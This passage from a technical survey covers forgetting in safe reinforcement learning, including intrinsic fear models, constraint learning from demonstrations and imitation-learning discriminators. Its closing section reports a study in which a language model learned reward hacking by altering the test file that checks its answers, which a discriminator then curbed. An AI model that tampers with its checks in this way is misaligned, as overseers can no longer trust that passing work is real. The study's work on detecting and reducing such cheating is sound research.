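The cleanest test of whether missing examples cause relapse would continue training two copies of one trained agent on fixed data at the same learning rate, with attempted catastrophes left out of one copy's data. If only that copy relapsed, the missing examples would be the cause. Neither Lipton's team nor Saunders's ran this comparison. The closest experiment was by Lipton's team, which replayed catastrophes to the deep Q-network more often, but this did not help.

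Whatever the cause, the agent's own policy relapsed in these experiments. The plain deep Q-network had no danger model. In Pong, the blocker stopped training once it took over from the human, and it still blocked every attempt while the agent's policy fluctuated. These results show why an agent may need a separate danger model, but they are only indirect evidence that such a model would forget if it kept training on the agent's new data.

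### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Adventure Seeker or the Pong test with a current method, and later work mostly covers one part of the loop at a time.

The closest repetition with PPO is in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, where a navigation agent still crashed periodically after very long training. The agent received a penalty of 1 for each collision and a reward of 1 for reaching the target. To test whether forgetting caused the crashes, the researchers saved the starting positions of episodes that ended badly and began some later episodes from them. The agent drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. Average reward combines crashes and successes, so this result doesn't show whether repeating those starting positions prevented crashes.

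Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied a problem structured like Adventure Seeker. Their agents bid in repeated auctions in which any bid above 5 wins and the winner pays what it bid. The best bid is therefore just above 5, but bidding slightly less earns nothing. The agents started by bidding around 10 and had to learn to bid less. One type of agent, an actor-critic, has a policy network and a second network that estimates future reward. At one learning rate, all three actor-critic runs improved substantially, then dropped to almost zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training.

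The researchers found that an agent performing well near the threshold could cross it for reasons other than forgetting or missing examples of failure. A single large update could carry the policy past it. When they limited the size of updates, every run of REINFORCE, a simpler method without a value network, kept a high reward, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed. Near one collapse, the value network's errors were large enough to reverse the ranking of winning and losing bids.

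What happens after the collapse is different from Adventure Seeker. REINFORCE changes its policy in the direction

$$\hat g = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t$$

where θ stands for the policy network's weights and G is the total reward from step t onward. If an agent loses every auction, every G is zero and so is the update. The bidding agent has no signal to lead it back, whereas a player that falls off the hill at least gets new evidence that falling is bad. A collapse of this kind looks like one permanent failure in the training log, not a series of relapses.

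Recent studies give better evidence that agents lose a skill when their training data no longer includes enough examples of it. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three algorithms on four parking tasks, with 500,000 training steps on each. After the switch from perpendicular to diagonal parking, PPO got worse at perpendicular parking, and so did Drama, which learns a model of its environment. SAC, which trains from a large replay buffer, kept its earlier skills as long as the buffer still held enough examples of them. Sanati and colleagues likewise found that small buffers made forgetting in Q-learning high and unstable.

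In the parking study, though, the researchers removed the old data by changing the task. An agent that avoids a catastrophe stops collecting examples of it, and collects some again if it relapses. The parking agents got no new examples of the old task while they trained on the next one, so their results can't show how often an agent left to itself would relapse and recover.

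## Intrinsic fear: a separate model with a permanent memory of danger

Lipton and colleagues also proposed a remedy called intrinsic fear. The agent keeps its deep Q-network and gets a separate fear model, which trains on a store of danger states that only grows, so its data still include those states long after the agent has learned to avoid them. The Future of Life Institute listed the work among the safe-exploration papers at the Reliable ML workshop. The team later added more Atari games and two theorems.

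### The algorithm

The method assumes that the agent can recognize a catastrophe once it has happened, as a car can with an impact sensor. Nobody has to know in advance which states lead to one. Training repeats four operations:

1. The agent takes an action and stores the step in an ordinary replay buffer.
2. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the agent copies the last k states of the episode into a danger buffer, where k is the fear radius. The earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all its states count as dangerous.
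3. The deep Q-network trains on a batch from the replay buffer, with a penalty for fear in its target.
4. The fear model F trains on a separate batch. Half of it comes from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.

F has the same architecture as the deep Q-network except for its output, a single number between 0 and 1. The new target for the Q-network is

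$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda_t\, F(s_{t+1}), \qquad \lambda_t = \min\!\left(\lambda,\ \frac{\lambda\, t}{k_\lambda}\right)$$

where λ is the fear factor and k_λ is the number of steps over which the penalty grows to full strength. (The paper's own formula leaves out γ.) In the roof example, the target for a step out to the rim was 32. With λ at 10 and a fear score of 0.5 for the rim, it drops to 27.

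The gradual start is useful because an untrained fear model gives arbitrary scores. With λ at 40 and an initial score of about 0.5 everywhere, the full penalty would be 20 per step in a game whose rewards never exceed 1. Lipton and colleagues found that training with large fear factors was more stable when they phased the factors in.

Half of every batch consists of danger states, so the fear model keeps training on them even when the agent rarely encounters them. A batch of 32 states includes 16 danger states, whether the last fall was a hundred steps ago or a hundred million. However, F's output is no longer a true probability of catastrophe, because danger is far rarer in the agent's experience than in the batches.

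Rehearsal does not cover all dangers equally, though. Cart-Pole has four kinds of catastrophe, since the pole can fall left or right and the cart can run off either end of the track. If 99 percent of the stored danger states come from falling poles, a batch of 32 includes a state from a cart running off the track only about once in six updates, and storing more pole falls would make that rarer.

### Two versions of the safe buffer

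The paper's prose and its algorithm listing differ on what enters the safe buffer. According to the prose, only episodes that end in a catastrophe contribute safe states. In the final listing, the agent adds safe states after every step that does not end in a catastrophe, taking everything from the start of the episode up to just outside the fear radius. Leaving out the most recent states makes sense, because a state can't be labeled safe until the agent has survived the next k steps. Taken literally, though, the rule adds the same states repeatedly. In a 100-step episode with a radius of 5, the first state enters the buffer more than 90 times.

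This discrepancy matters for forgetting. Under the rule in the prose, both buffers stop changing when catastrophes stop. The fear model then trains on a fixed set of examples, so the agent's new behavior can't make it forget earlier dangers. The new behavior also can't correct a false alarm, because a long safe episode adds nothing to the fear model's data.

Under the rule in the listing, the safe half of each batch comes increasingly from states the current policy visits. This lets the model correct false alarms, but it also means the danger zone can shrink. If the agent often visits the outer edge of the zone and survives, those visits enter the safe buffer, the danger score there drops, and the agent has less reason to stay away. The danger buffer still holds every state that came before a fall, so the scores closest to the catastrophe should drop the least.

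### Near misses in place of falls

Even a fear model that never forgets does not stop the Q-network from forgetting, because the penalty λF(s′) enters training only through steps in the replay buffer. Once none of those steps leads into the danger zone, the policy can drift back toward it as before.

The fear model penalizes every step into the outer part of the danger zone, even if the agent comes back unharmed. Without a fear model, the agent's data contain no new warning until it falls. Lipton and colleagues explain that the penalty lets an oscillating policy drift close to a catastrophe and correct itself without experiencing it again. They compare this to a parent scolding a child for running around with a knife, so that the child learns without stabbing anyone.

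The correction has to come before the agent crosses the zone. In the hill game Adventure Seeker, a player who moves right at every step crosses a five-step zone in about five steps. A large replay buffer would rarely supply those steps for training in that time. The fear model is therefore better suited to gradual drift, where the player hovers at the outer edge and collects many penalties, than to a sudden collapse of the policy. The game's noise also helps, because it occasionally pushes a cautious player into the zone.

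### Settings and results

For Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set the fear radius to 5 and λ to 40, with λ reaching full strength after 1,000 moves. Both the Q-network and the fear model had one hidden layer of 128 units. For Cart-Pole, they set the radius to 20. For the three Atari games, they used a radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5, and counted the loss of a life as a catastrophe.

| Environment | Catastrophe | Fear radius | Result with the fear model |
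|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | 5 | Catastrophes stopped within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Pole falls or cart leaves the track | 20 | Far fewer catastrophes than the plain network |
| Seaquest | Losing a life | 5 | Higher reward, similar catastrophe rate |
| Asteroids | Losing a life | 5 | Better than the plain network |
| Freeway | Being hit by a car | 5 | Learned to score; the plain network never did |

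Adventure Seeker gives the clearest result. The agent with the plain network kept falling at a constant rate, while every agent with a fear model stopped falling for the rest of the experiment. If each of those 14 runs ended in a fall, the danger buffer held only about 70 states. That was enough for a game whose state is a single number, but 70 camera images would cover few of the dangerous situations a robot could face.

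In Seaquest, a submarine game where the player shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen, the agents with fear lost fewer lives early on. Later they accepted more deaths in exchange for more points. This trade is reasonable if the points outweigh the penalty, but it means the fear model did not prevent what the designers had labeled a catastrophe. Losing a life may also be the wrong event to label a catastrophe, because the method assumes that a good policy almost never comes near one, and even a strong Seaquest player may score more by risking a spare life.

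In Freeway, intrinsic fear instead helped the agent learn faster by giving it a more informative reward. The agent controls a chicken that scores only by crossing a busy road. Over a few thousand episodes, a deep Q-network exploring at random never scored a point, so it had no reward to learn from. The agent with intrinsic fear received a penalty signal whenever a car came close, and it soon learned to cross. Forgetting played no part in the difference, because the plain agent had never learned to cross.

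Only the two simple tasks therefore provide evidence about whether the method prevents relapse, and even they do not isolate the effect of the permanent memory. Lipton and colleagues compared agents that had a fear model with agents that had none. The fear model both keeps old examples of danger and spreads the warning over several steps before the catastrophe. Comparing a fear model that has the permanent danger buffer with one trained only on recent experience would separate the two effects.

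Some researchers suspected that off-policy learning caused the plain network's trouble. In response, Lipton and colleagues ran a variant based on expected SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. The variant did not solve the problem on either simple task, so off-policy learning is an unlikely explanation. This result alone doesn't establish that missing danger examples were the cause.

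### Why a short fear radius failed on Cart-Pole

The team first tried a shorter radius on Cart-Pole, and the results varied widely. Some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, compared with the plain network's typical 4,000 to 5,000. In the runs that failed, the fear model's score rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the better runs, the model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from imminent disaster.

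One step of Cart-Pole lasts 0.02 seconds, so a fear radius of five steps gives 0.1 seconds of warning and a radius of twenty gives 0.4 seconds. Once a fall is inevitable, pushing left and pushing right lead to the same penalty, so the penalty can't help the agent choose between them. It can only lower the value of earlier states through the Q-network's own estimates. A fear model with too short a radius thus amounts to a larger penalty for falling, which the Q-network can forget like any other penalty. A wider radius also penalizes states where the agent can still avoid falling.

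A wider radius can also mark safe states as dangerous, because the fear model labels states by their distance in time from a catastrophe, whatever caused it. Twenty steps before a fall, the pole may have been almost upright, and a later clumsy push may have caused the fall. The earlier state still gets the label 1, although a better policy would have been safe there. In Adventure Seeker, a radius of 20 would extend the danger zone down to a height of about 0.80 for a player who keeps moving right, even though a careful player can stay near 0.9 without falling.

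The right radius therefore depends on how long the agent needs to recover. Lipton and colleagues concede that the method may fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, since no earlier state can then serve as a warning.

### How much reward fear can cost

A penalty for fear changes the objective, so an agent could learn to be safe and unproductive. The first theorem limits this loss. Assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and let η(π) be the average reward per step that policy π earns. (With discounting, the average is a weighted one, on the same scale.) Let η_F(π) be the same average after subtracting the fear penalties. The policy π* is the best one for the original task, and π̃ is the best one when the penalties count. If π* spends at most a share ε of its steps in the danger zone, then

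$$\eta(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \eta(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; \eta_F(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

The fearful policy therefore loses at most λε of average reward. The proof takes four steps:

1. Run π* with the penalties switched on. Each step in the danger zone costs at most λ, because F is at most 1, and steps elsewhere cost nothing. The average penalty is at most λε, so η_F(π*) ≥ η(π*) − λε.
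2. By definition, π̃ does at least as well as any other policy when the penalties count. Hence η_F(π̃) ≥ η_F(π*), which gives the last inequality in the chain.
3. Penalties are never negative, so removing them from π̃ can't lower its average. Hence η(π̃) ≥ η_F(π̃).
4. No policy beats π* on the original task, so η(π*) ≥ η(π̃).

The usefulness of the bound depends on both λ and ε. With λ = 40, as on Adventure Seeker, and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 on a scale where the largest possible average is 1. At ε = 0.025 the bound reaches 1, which is already the most any policy can lose. With this λ, the bound is therefore useful only if the best policy spends less than one step in 40 in the danger zone. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.025, the loss is at most 0.0125.

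A large λ can keep the player away from danger even after the fear model has partly forgotten it, an advantage the theorem doesn't account for. In Adventure Seeker, moving from a height of 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.05 to the reward of each step. With λ at 40, a difference of only 0.00125 in fear score cancels that gain, so the model could lose most of the difference between its scores for the two heights and still deter the player. With λ at 0.5, the scores would have to differ by 0.1. Designers therefore have to choose between tolerance for partial forgetting and a tight bound on lost reward.

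### Does Adventure Seeker meet the assumption?

Read literally, the bound gives no useful guarantee for Adventure Seeker. Lipton and colleagues measure the distance to a catastrophe by the shortest sequence of steps that could lead there. The noise in Adventure Seeker is Gaussian, which has no upper limit, so the agent could in principle fall from any position in one step. Every state is therefore a danger state, and ε is 1.

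A more sensible reading ignores extremely unlikely jumps. Five moves to the right cover 0.05, so the danger zone at the top starts at about 0.95. How close to the drop the best policy works depends on how much the agent values future reward, because it loses all later reward if it falls. By a rough calculation, the best threshold is just below 0.95 for a discount factor of 0.99. Noise then carries the player into the danger zone on at least a third of its steps once it has climbed the hill. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best threshold drops to about 0.935 and the share of steps to around a tenth. Both shares are far above the limit of 0.025.

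The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the game that its inventors built to demonstrate the problem. The proof can still yield a useful bound, because its first step works for any policy, not just the best one. The player with a threshold of 0.9 averages about 0.9 per step after the climb and enters the danger zone on fewer than 1 step in 1,000, so the best fearful policy has to earn at least 0.9 − 0.04 = 0.86 per step after the climb. Avoiding falls thus lowers the average only modestly from the best possible value of about 0.95.

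### Errors in the fear model

The first theorem assumes a perfect fear model. The second asks what happens when the agent learns F from N examples and gets some of it wrong. Let L be the average loss, measured with the correct penalties, from following the policy that looks best under the learned model. If the agent plans with the task's own discount factor, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

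$$L = O\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{VC(\mathcal F) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}\right)$$

The script F is the set of candidate classifiers for the fear model. Its VC dimension, VC(F), measures the set's flexibility as the largest number of states that its classifiers can label in every possible way. The set of classifiers that pick a single threshold on a line has a VC dimension of 1, and neural networks have a far larger one. The O omits a constant factor. Under this bound, more flexible fear models need more examples, a larger λ magnifies their mistakes, and doubling the number of examples halves the limit on the loss. A rate this fast requires that some classifier in the set label every state correctly.

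The theorem also covers an agent that plans with a smaller discount factor than the task's. Such an agent looks less far ahead, so errors in the fear model have less time to add up, but it gives too little weight to distant rewards. The full bound has a second term for this loss.

More examples help only if they come from the states that matter. The theorem assumes that the fear model's examples follow the same distribution as the states that the resulting policy visits. During training this can't be exactly true, because the fear model learns from the states of one policy and then helps to produce the next. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term for the shift. If ω_t(s) is the share of time that the policy at update t spends in state s, the extra loss is at most proportional to

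$$\lambda \int \big|\,\omega_{t+1}(s) - \omega_t(s)\,\big|\; ds$$

They expect this term to shrink as successive fear models, and with them successive policies, become more alike.

The term does not shrink in a relapse. Suppose that the current policy never visits the edge and that the fear model has forgotten the danger there. The model makes no errors on the states the agent visits, so the first part of the bound looks good. If the next policy then spends 5 percent of its time at the edge, the integral is 0.1, because it counts both the 5 percent gained at the edge and the 5 percent lost from other states. With λ at 40, the extra term is 4. Reward per step never exceeds 1 in this game, so the bound is too loose to rule out the disaster.

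Neither theorem proves that the fear model retains what it learned about old catastrophes. The first assumes that F is correct, and the second limits the harm from errors on states like those in the training data. The danger buffer is meant to prevent forgetting by supplying old catastrophes for half of each training batch. This is a sensible design, but it deliberately shifts the training data away from the current policy's distribution, which violates the second theorem's assumptions.

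### Criticisms and later methods

An agent with intrinsic fear has to suffer catastrophes before it can learn to fear them, so the method offers no protection against the first one. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, object to methods that must sample dangerous states, because those states may damage a robot. That objection applies to intrinsic fear, but the method assumes very little. It is meant for teams that can recognize a catastrophe only when it happens, since a team that knows the dangerous states in advance can simply forbid them.

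Sanchez and colleagues get their danger examples from a teacher instead. Their agent receives a few short sequences of images showing how something goes wrong, and it stores an encoding of each sequence in memory. While acting, it compares its three most recent observations with the stored sequences and receives a negative reward when they are similar. In a simulated walk along a sidewalk, the agent learned to avoid mistakes that end the episode, even though the environment gives no penalty for them.

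The examples in this memory come from outside, so they don't depend on what the current policy visits, and the agent doesn't lose them by avoiding danger. But the memory covers only the dangers that somebody thought to show, and the method assumes that the teacher is entirely reliable. The researchers also changed the level of similarity that triggers fear, which produced a range of behaviors that they liken to anxiety disorders.

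People can also supply the signal without choosing examples. McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Visceral Machines*, trained a reward function on human pulse measurements, which reflect the body's response to risks such as taking a bend too fast. In a simulated driving task, this sped up learning and reduced collisions during training. Here too, the warning comes from human experience, so the agent doesn't have to crash to get it.

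Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, cite intrinsic fear as a precedent but attribute repeated violations largely to underestimated costs. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. For example, suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The lower estimate averages 0.75, so on average the agent expects less harm than it will cause. Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two established methods with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found that both methods consistently underestimated the cost.

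Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost when the agent comes close to one. It measures closeness in a compressed description of the state. If l is the distance to a stored unsafe state, the similarity is

$$K = \frac{0.001}{l^2 + 0.001}$$

The similarity is 1 for an identical state and about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. To get the extra cost, the method sums the similarities to the nearest stored states, takes the square root and rescales the result.

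Unlike intrinsic fear, MICE stores the unsafe states that the previous iteration's policy encountered. Gao and colleagues choose recent examples to keep the memory aligned with the current policy. That policy may well be most likely to repeat its latest mistakes, and it may never revisit the places in old examples. But if a policy has learned to avoid all unsafe states, it produces no new examples for the next memory. A rule that discards all older examples would then leave the memory empty just when the agent's other networks stop receiving examples of danger.

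The extra cost also fades by design. At the nth update, the method first raises its weight if the cost estimate is too low, or lowers it if the estimate is too high, and then multiplies it by γⁿ. Without these corrections, and with γ at 0.99, the weight falls to about 12 percent of its starting value after 20 updates. This fading allows the cost estimates to converge. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations during training than with earlier methods, at similar reward, so a memory can help without being permanent. However, their result concerns errors in estimating danger that the agent still encounters, and the permanent buffer is meant for danger it has stopped encountering.

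## Constraint models retrained against the current policy

The most direct evidence that a danger model itself forgets comes from inverse constraint learning, which uses demonstrations of safe behavior to infer what is forbidden. Many of these methods retrain the danger model each round on data from the latest policy, then discard the data. Once the policy avoids a danger, the model trains without any examples of it.

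### Learning constraints from demonstrations

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whatever its task. Designers can easily forget to write such a rule down, but people who demonstrate the tasks follow it anyway. The paper's method uses their demonstrations and each task's reward function to forbid behavior that would have earned the demonstrators more reward but that they chose to avoid.

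On the roof, suppose experienced roofers show how to clear moss and never go closer to the drop than position 2. Training then alternates between a policy and a constraint network, which here is a classifier:

1. The policy trains on reward alone and works at the rim.
2. The network trains to distinguish the policy's states from the roofers' states. Only the policy visits position 1, so the network marks position 1 as forbidden.
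3. The policy trains again, now with a penalty for forbidden states, and moves back to position 2.
4. The network trains again on the roofers' states and the new policy's states, and the next round begins.

Unlike a fear model, the constraint network can learn without any recorded falls. Its labels come from comparing the policy with the roofers, and the policy can visit the rim in a simulator.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use a network ζ(s) whose output is between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Given N states from the demonstrations D and M states from the current policy's runs P, the network minimizes

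$$\mathcal L = -\frac1N\sum_{s\in D}\log\zeta(s)\;-\;\frac1M\sum_{s\in P}\log\big(1-\zeta(s)\big)$$

If the demonstrators spend a share p_D(s) of their time in state s and the policy spends a share p_P(s), the best output for that state is

$$\zeta(s)=\frac{p_D(s)}{p_D(s)+p_P(s)}$$

In the first round, the formula gives 0 for position 1 because only the policy goes there. In the second round, the policy no longer goes there either, so both shares are zero and the formula is undefined. The loss no longer constrains the score at the rim, so that score depends on how the network generalizes from other positions.

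States that the policy and the demonstrators visit equally often score 0.5. The policy visits both safe and unsafe states, so Peng and Billard treat its states as unlabeled and lower the threshold for "forbidden" from 0.5 to 0.2 in two of their three tasks. At 0.2, a state counts as forbidden only if the policy visits it at least four times as often as the demonstrators do.

### Constraint forgetting

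Peng and Billard call it constraint forgetting when the network loses a forbidden region that it found in an earlier round. In their example, two rectangles are forbidden. In the first round the policy crosses the left rectangle, and the network learns that it is forbidden. By the second round the policy has moved away, so there are no data from the left rectangle, and small errors in the network's output can mark that rectangle as permitted again. By the third round the policy almost matches the demonstrations, and an update can change the network nearly at random.

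They also observed this in practice, in a run of an earlier method called MECL, which Malik and colleagues published in 2021. The task, Point-Obstacle, has a simulated point robot that must reach a target on the far side of an irregular obstacle. A region on the left is also off limits, so the robot has to pass on the right. MECL received six safe demonstrations and alternated between training the policy and training the constraint network:

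- In iteration 18, the network marked most of the forbidden area correctly.
- In iteration 26, the policy was close to the demonstrations, and the network had lost part of the area it had marked before.
- In iteration 30, the policy had shifted to the left and was violating the true constraint.

This is better evidence about danger models than the Pong or Adventure Seeker experiments, where researchers saw only the agent's behavior relapse. Here they could plot the danger model's output over the whole area and compare it with the true constraint, and the model had forgotten part of the constraint before the agent violated it. This is still one run of one method, so it doesn't show how often such relapses happen or how much area a network typically forgets.

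Forgetting may also be biased toward treating states as permitted. To limit overfitting, Peng and Billard's loss includes a term that raises the score of states drawn uniformly from the whole state space, which moves those scores toward "permitted." In a region that neither the policy nor the demonstrators visit, only this term acts on the score directly.

### Why overlap makes updates conflict

Conflicting labels add to the problem of missing data. When the policy behaves like the demonstrators, the same state appears in training twice, once labeled "permitted" and once labeled "forbidden." Suppose an average batch contains two copies of position 2 from the policy and two from the roofers. A batch with three from the policy and one from the roofers lowers the position's score, and a batch with the opposite mix raises it. These changes cancel out over time at position 2, but each one also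 shifts the score at position 1, where no data correct it.

Training is supposed to produce this overlap. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the goal as a constraint under which a reward-seeking policy produces the same trajectories as the demonstrators. As training approaches this goal, the latest data contain less information about what is forbidden.

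Overlap can also make a policy too cautious. Peng and Billard reran Malik's original code on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, and compared MECL with an ordinary binary classifier. The classifier scored states that the policy shared with the demonstrators at 0.5, so the policy incurred costs even when it behaved exactly like them. The cost limit was zero, so the penalty multiplier kept rising and the policy earned less reward. When the researchers treated only states scoring below 0.2 as forbidden, the multiplier leveled off and the reward reached MECL's level.

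The constraints that MECL and the ordinary classifier had learned were about equally accurate all along. A policy's reward and violations are therefore unreliable measures of what a constraint network has retained, because they also depend on how the policy was trained. Checking for forgetting requires comparing the network's output with the true constraint.

### Storing forbidden states

Peng and Billard's remedy is constraint memory replay. In each round, the method saves the states it rates most likely to be forbidden, then trains the constraint network on them in every later round. On the roof, states from position 1 would stay in the training data, labeled "forbidden", after the robot had moved back.

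The researchers tested the method with and without this memory, and against MECL, in three simulated tasks. They measured the accuracy of a constraint by intersection over union, which is the number of points that are both truly forbidden and marked as forbidden by the network, divided by the number that are at least one of these. If 100 points are truly forbidden and the network marks 120, 90 of them correctly, the accuracy is 90/130, or 69 percent. The violation rate is the share of steps on which the policy breaks the true constraint.

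Peng and Billard report both measures as learning curves, averaged over five runs, and give no table of final values. Their findings were:

| Task | True constraint | Effect of adding the memory | Full method compared with MECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Stay between two walls while circling | More accurate constraint | More accurate, fewer violations |
| Point-Obstacle | Go around an irregular obstacle on the right | Largest gain in accuracy | More accurate, fewer violations |
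| Ant-Wall | Keep a four-legged robot on one side of a wall | Minor gain | Little difference; no violations by the full method |

In Point-Obstacle, the accuracy of the version without the memory oscillated constantly after 2 million steps, which fits the repeated loss and recovery that the loop should produce. The memory made little difference in Ant-Wall, where the constraint is a single straight boundary that a small network can represent easily.

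This comparison is the strongest test of forgetting in a danger model described so far, because the network kept training in both versions and only the memory differed. But the memory both preserves old examples and adds more forbidden states to the training data, and either could improve accuracy. A version that added the same number of extra forbidden states from the latest round would separate the two effects. The written analysis attributes better accuracy to the memory but gives no figure for the violations it prevented.

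### Wrong judgments are stored too

A fear model's danger buffer contains states that came before real catastrophes, while a constraint memory contains states that the method itself classified as forbidden, and that classification can be wrong. If an early policy enters a harmless corner of the roof where the roofers happened not to work, the method may store that corner as forbidden. The policy then avoids it, and the roofers' demonstrations never change, so no later data contradict the mistake.

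Peng and Billard reduce this risk with a filter that passes on only runs that earn about as much reward as the demonstrations, or more, since a high reward suggests that the policy gained something by breaking a rule. A very poor policy differs from the demonstrators almost everywhere, so learning from its runs would forbid many harmless states and could make the next policy even worse.

A follow-up, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024), changed how the method chooses states to store. The method now selects states from high-reward runs that are more than a chosen distance from every demonstration, and it keeps them all for the rest of training. To refine the boundary, it also adds the state from each high-reward run that is closest to those already selected. This step can store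 a safe state as forbidden when the policy has merely found a shorter safe route than the demonstrator, because that run can count as high-reward.

The follow-up compared the new method with MECL on a robot arm that had to infer a speed limit from 30 demonstrations. Over eight runs, accuracy was 0.87 with the new method and 0.77 with MECL, and the arm broke the limit on 3.47 percent of steps with the new method and 28.1 percent with MECL. But the methods differ in several ways, and the follow-up did not test the memory separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the memory.

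Another of its tests shows how large the false alarms can be. An arm had to reach targets without hitting tall cylinders. The learned constraint covered 94.2 percent of the truly forbidden space, and the arm violated the true constraint on only 0.47 percent of steps. But only 47.6 percent of the space that the network marked as forbidden was truly forbidden. The memory may not be the cause, since ten demonstrations leave much of the safe space unvisited, but it does make such errors hard to undo.

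Kim and colleagues explain that sparse demonstrations lead to false alarms because a policy that explores widely visits almost every state, so the classifier can forbid every state the demonstrators didn't visit. In their maze experiment, a network trained on demonstrations of one route learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. A single network trained on demonstrations of all ten routes approximately recovered the real walls.

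Stored judgments can also become wrong when the robot changes. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, a larger set than the failures alone. For a car driving through a forest, this set includes the trees and every combination of position and speed from which the car can no longer avoid hitting one. A car with better brakes could safely enter some of those states, so a memory from the old car would contain some false alarms. A car with worse brakes would have to avoid additional states that are missing from the memory.

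### Training against every earlier policy

Kim and colleagues' method has a different safeguard built into its mathematics. It treats learning as a game between a policy and a constraint, and chooses each new constraint by its performance against all policies so far:

$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big]-R(c)$$

J(π, c) is the total cost of a run of policy π under constraint c, π_E is the demonstrators' policy, and T is the length of a run. R(c) keeps the constraint from changing too abruptly between rounds.

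Suppose the first roof policy spends its whole run at the rim and the second behaves like the roofers. Against the second policy alone, a constraint that bans the rim with a cost of 1 scores 0, the same as a constraint that forbids nothing, so there is no reason to keep the ban. Against both policies together, the ban scores 1 and the empty constraint still scores 0 (leaving R aside), so the ban is preferred.

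The method guarantees that, as the number of rounds grows, at least one of the constraints yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrators and violates the true constraint hardly more than they do. That constraint need not be the last one, so the final network may still have forgotten something, and Kim and colleagues use validation data to pick the best constraint. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates and that the candidates form a convex set, which neural networks generally do not.

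A network that trains on random samples from all rounds also faces the same dilution as an agent that keeps its whole history.

### Discriminators that forget earlier policies

The same problem affects discriminators, the classifiers used in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a policy learns to copy an expert by earning reward for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. A discriminator scores resemblance to the expert instead of danger, but like a constraint network, it trains on a fixed set of demonstrations and data from a changing policy.

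Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, measured what such a discriminator retains. They trained an agent on HalfCheetah with GAIL, a standard imitation method, and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained another policy from scratch on the true reward and kept its data from every stage, from clumsy to skilled. They then ran every saved discriminator on all these data. Early discriminators were good at telling clumsy behavior from the expert's. The final ones could no longer do so, and gave clumsy behavior more reward than skilled behavior.

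The early versions recognized the same data, so the final ones had forgotten how to. This forgetting does little harm while the policy remains skilled. But if the policy regressed, or if designers used the final discriminator to train a new policy, the reward would encourage the wrong behavior.

Luo and colleagues also tested a version of GAIL that stores all of the policy's past data. They used each learned reward to train new policies under changed gravity and measured how often the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether an update had improved the policy. Random guessing would agree with the true reward about half the time.

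| Task | Ordinary GAIL | GAIL with all past data |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Walker2d | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Storing the data helped in three tasks and hurt in HalfCheetah, where the researchers had demonstrated forgetting. The measure also depends on how well a reward transfers to a different gravity, so it does not test memory alone. Their method averages the rewards of many saved discriminators and reached at least 0.91 in every task. It also removes information about the robot's dynamics from the discriminator's input, which accounts for some of the gain. In HalfCheetah, when they varied only how often they saved a discriminator, larger collections generally did better.

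Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere*, provide weaker evidence. Their discriminator has to tell from a robot's position which skill the robot is using. When they trained it only on the latest 100,000 steps instead of the whole replay buffer, errors in the agent's value estimates were more likely to grow. They suggest forgetting as a possible explanation but did not test the discriminator on old data.

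### A language-model example from 2026

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, July 2026) applies a discriminator to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. The discriminator estimates the probability that an answer is a demonstration rather than the model's own. An answer that passes the check receives this probability as its reward, and one that fails receives zero.

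One of their tasks tests reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. The model must return its solution to an arithmetic puzzle along with the file that tests it, so it can cheat by altering the test. A model trained on the check alone soon did so. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, ending at 1 percent. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as typical of the model. In this task, the discriminator works much like a danger model for cheating.

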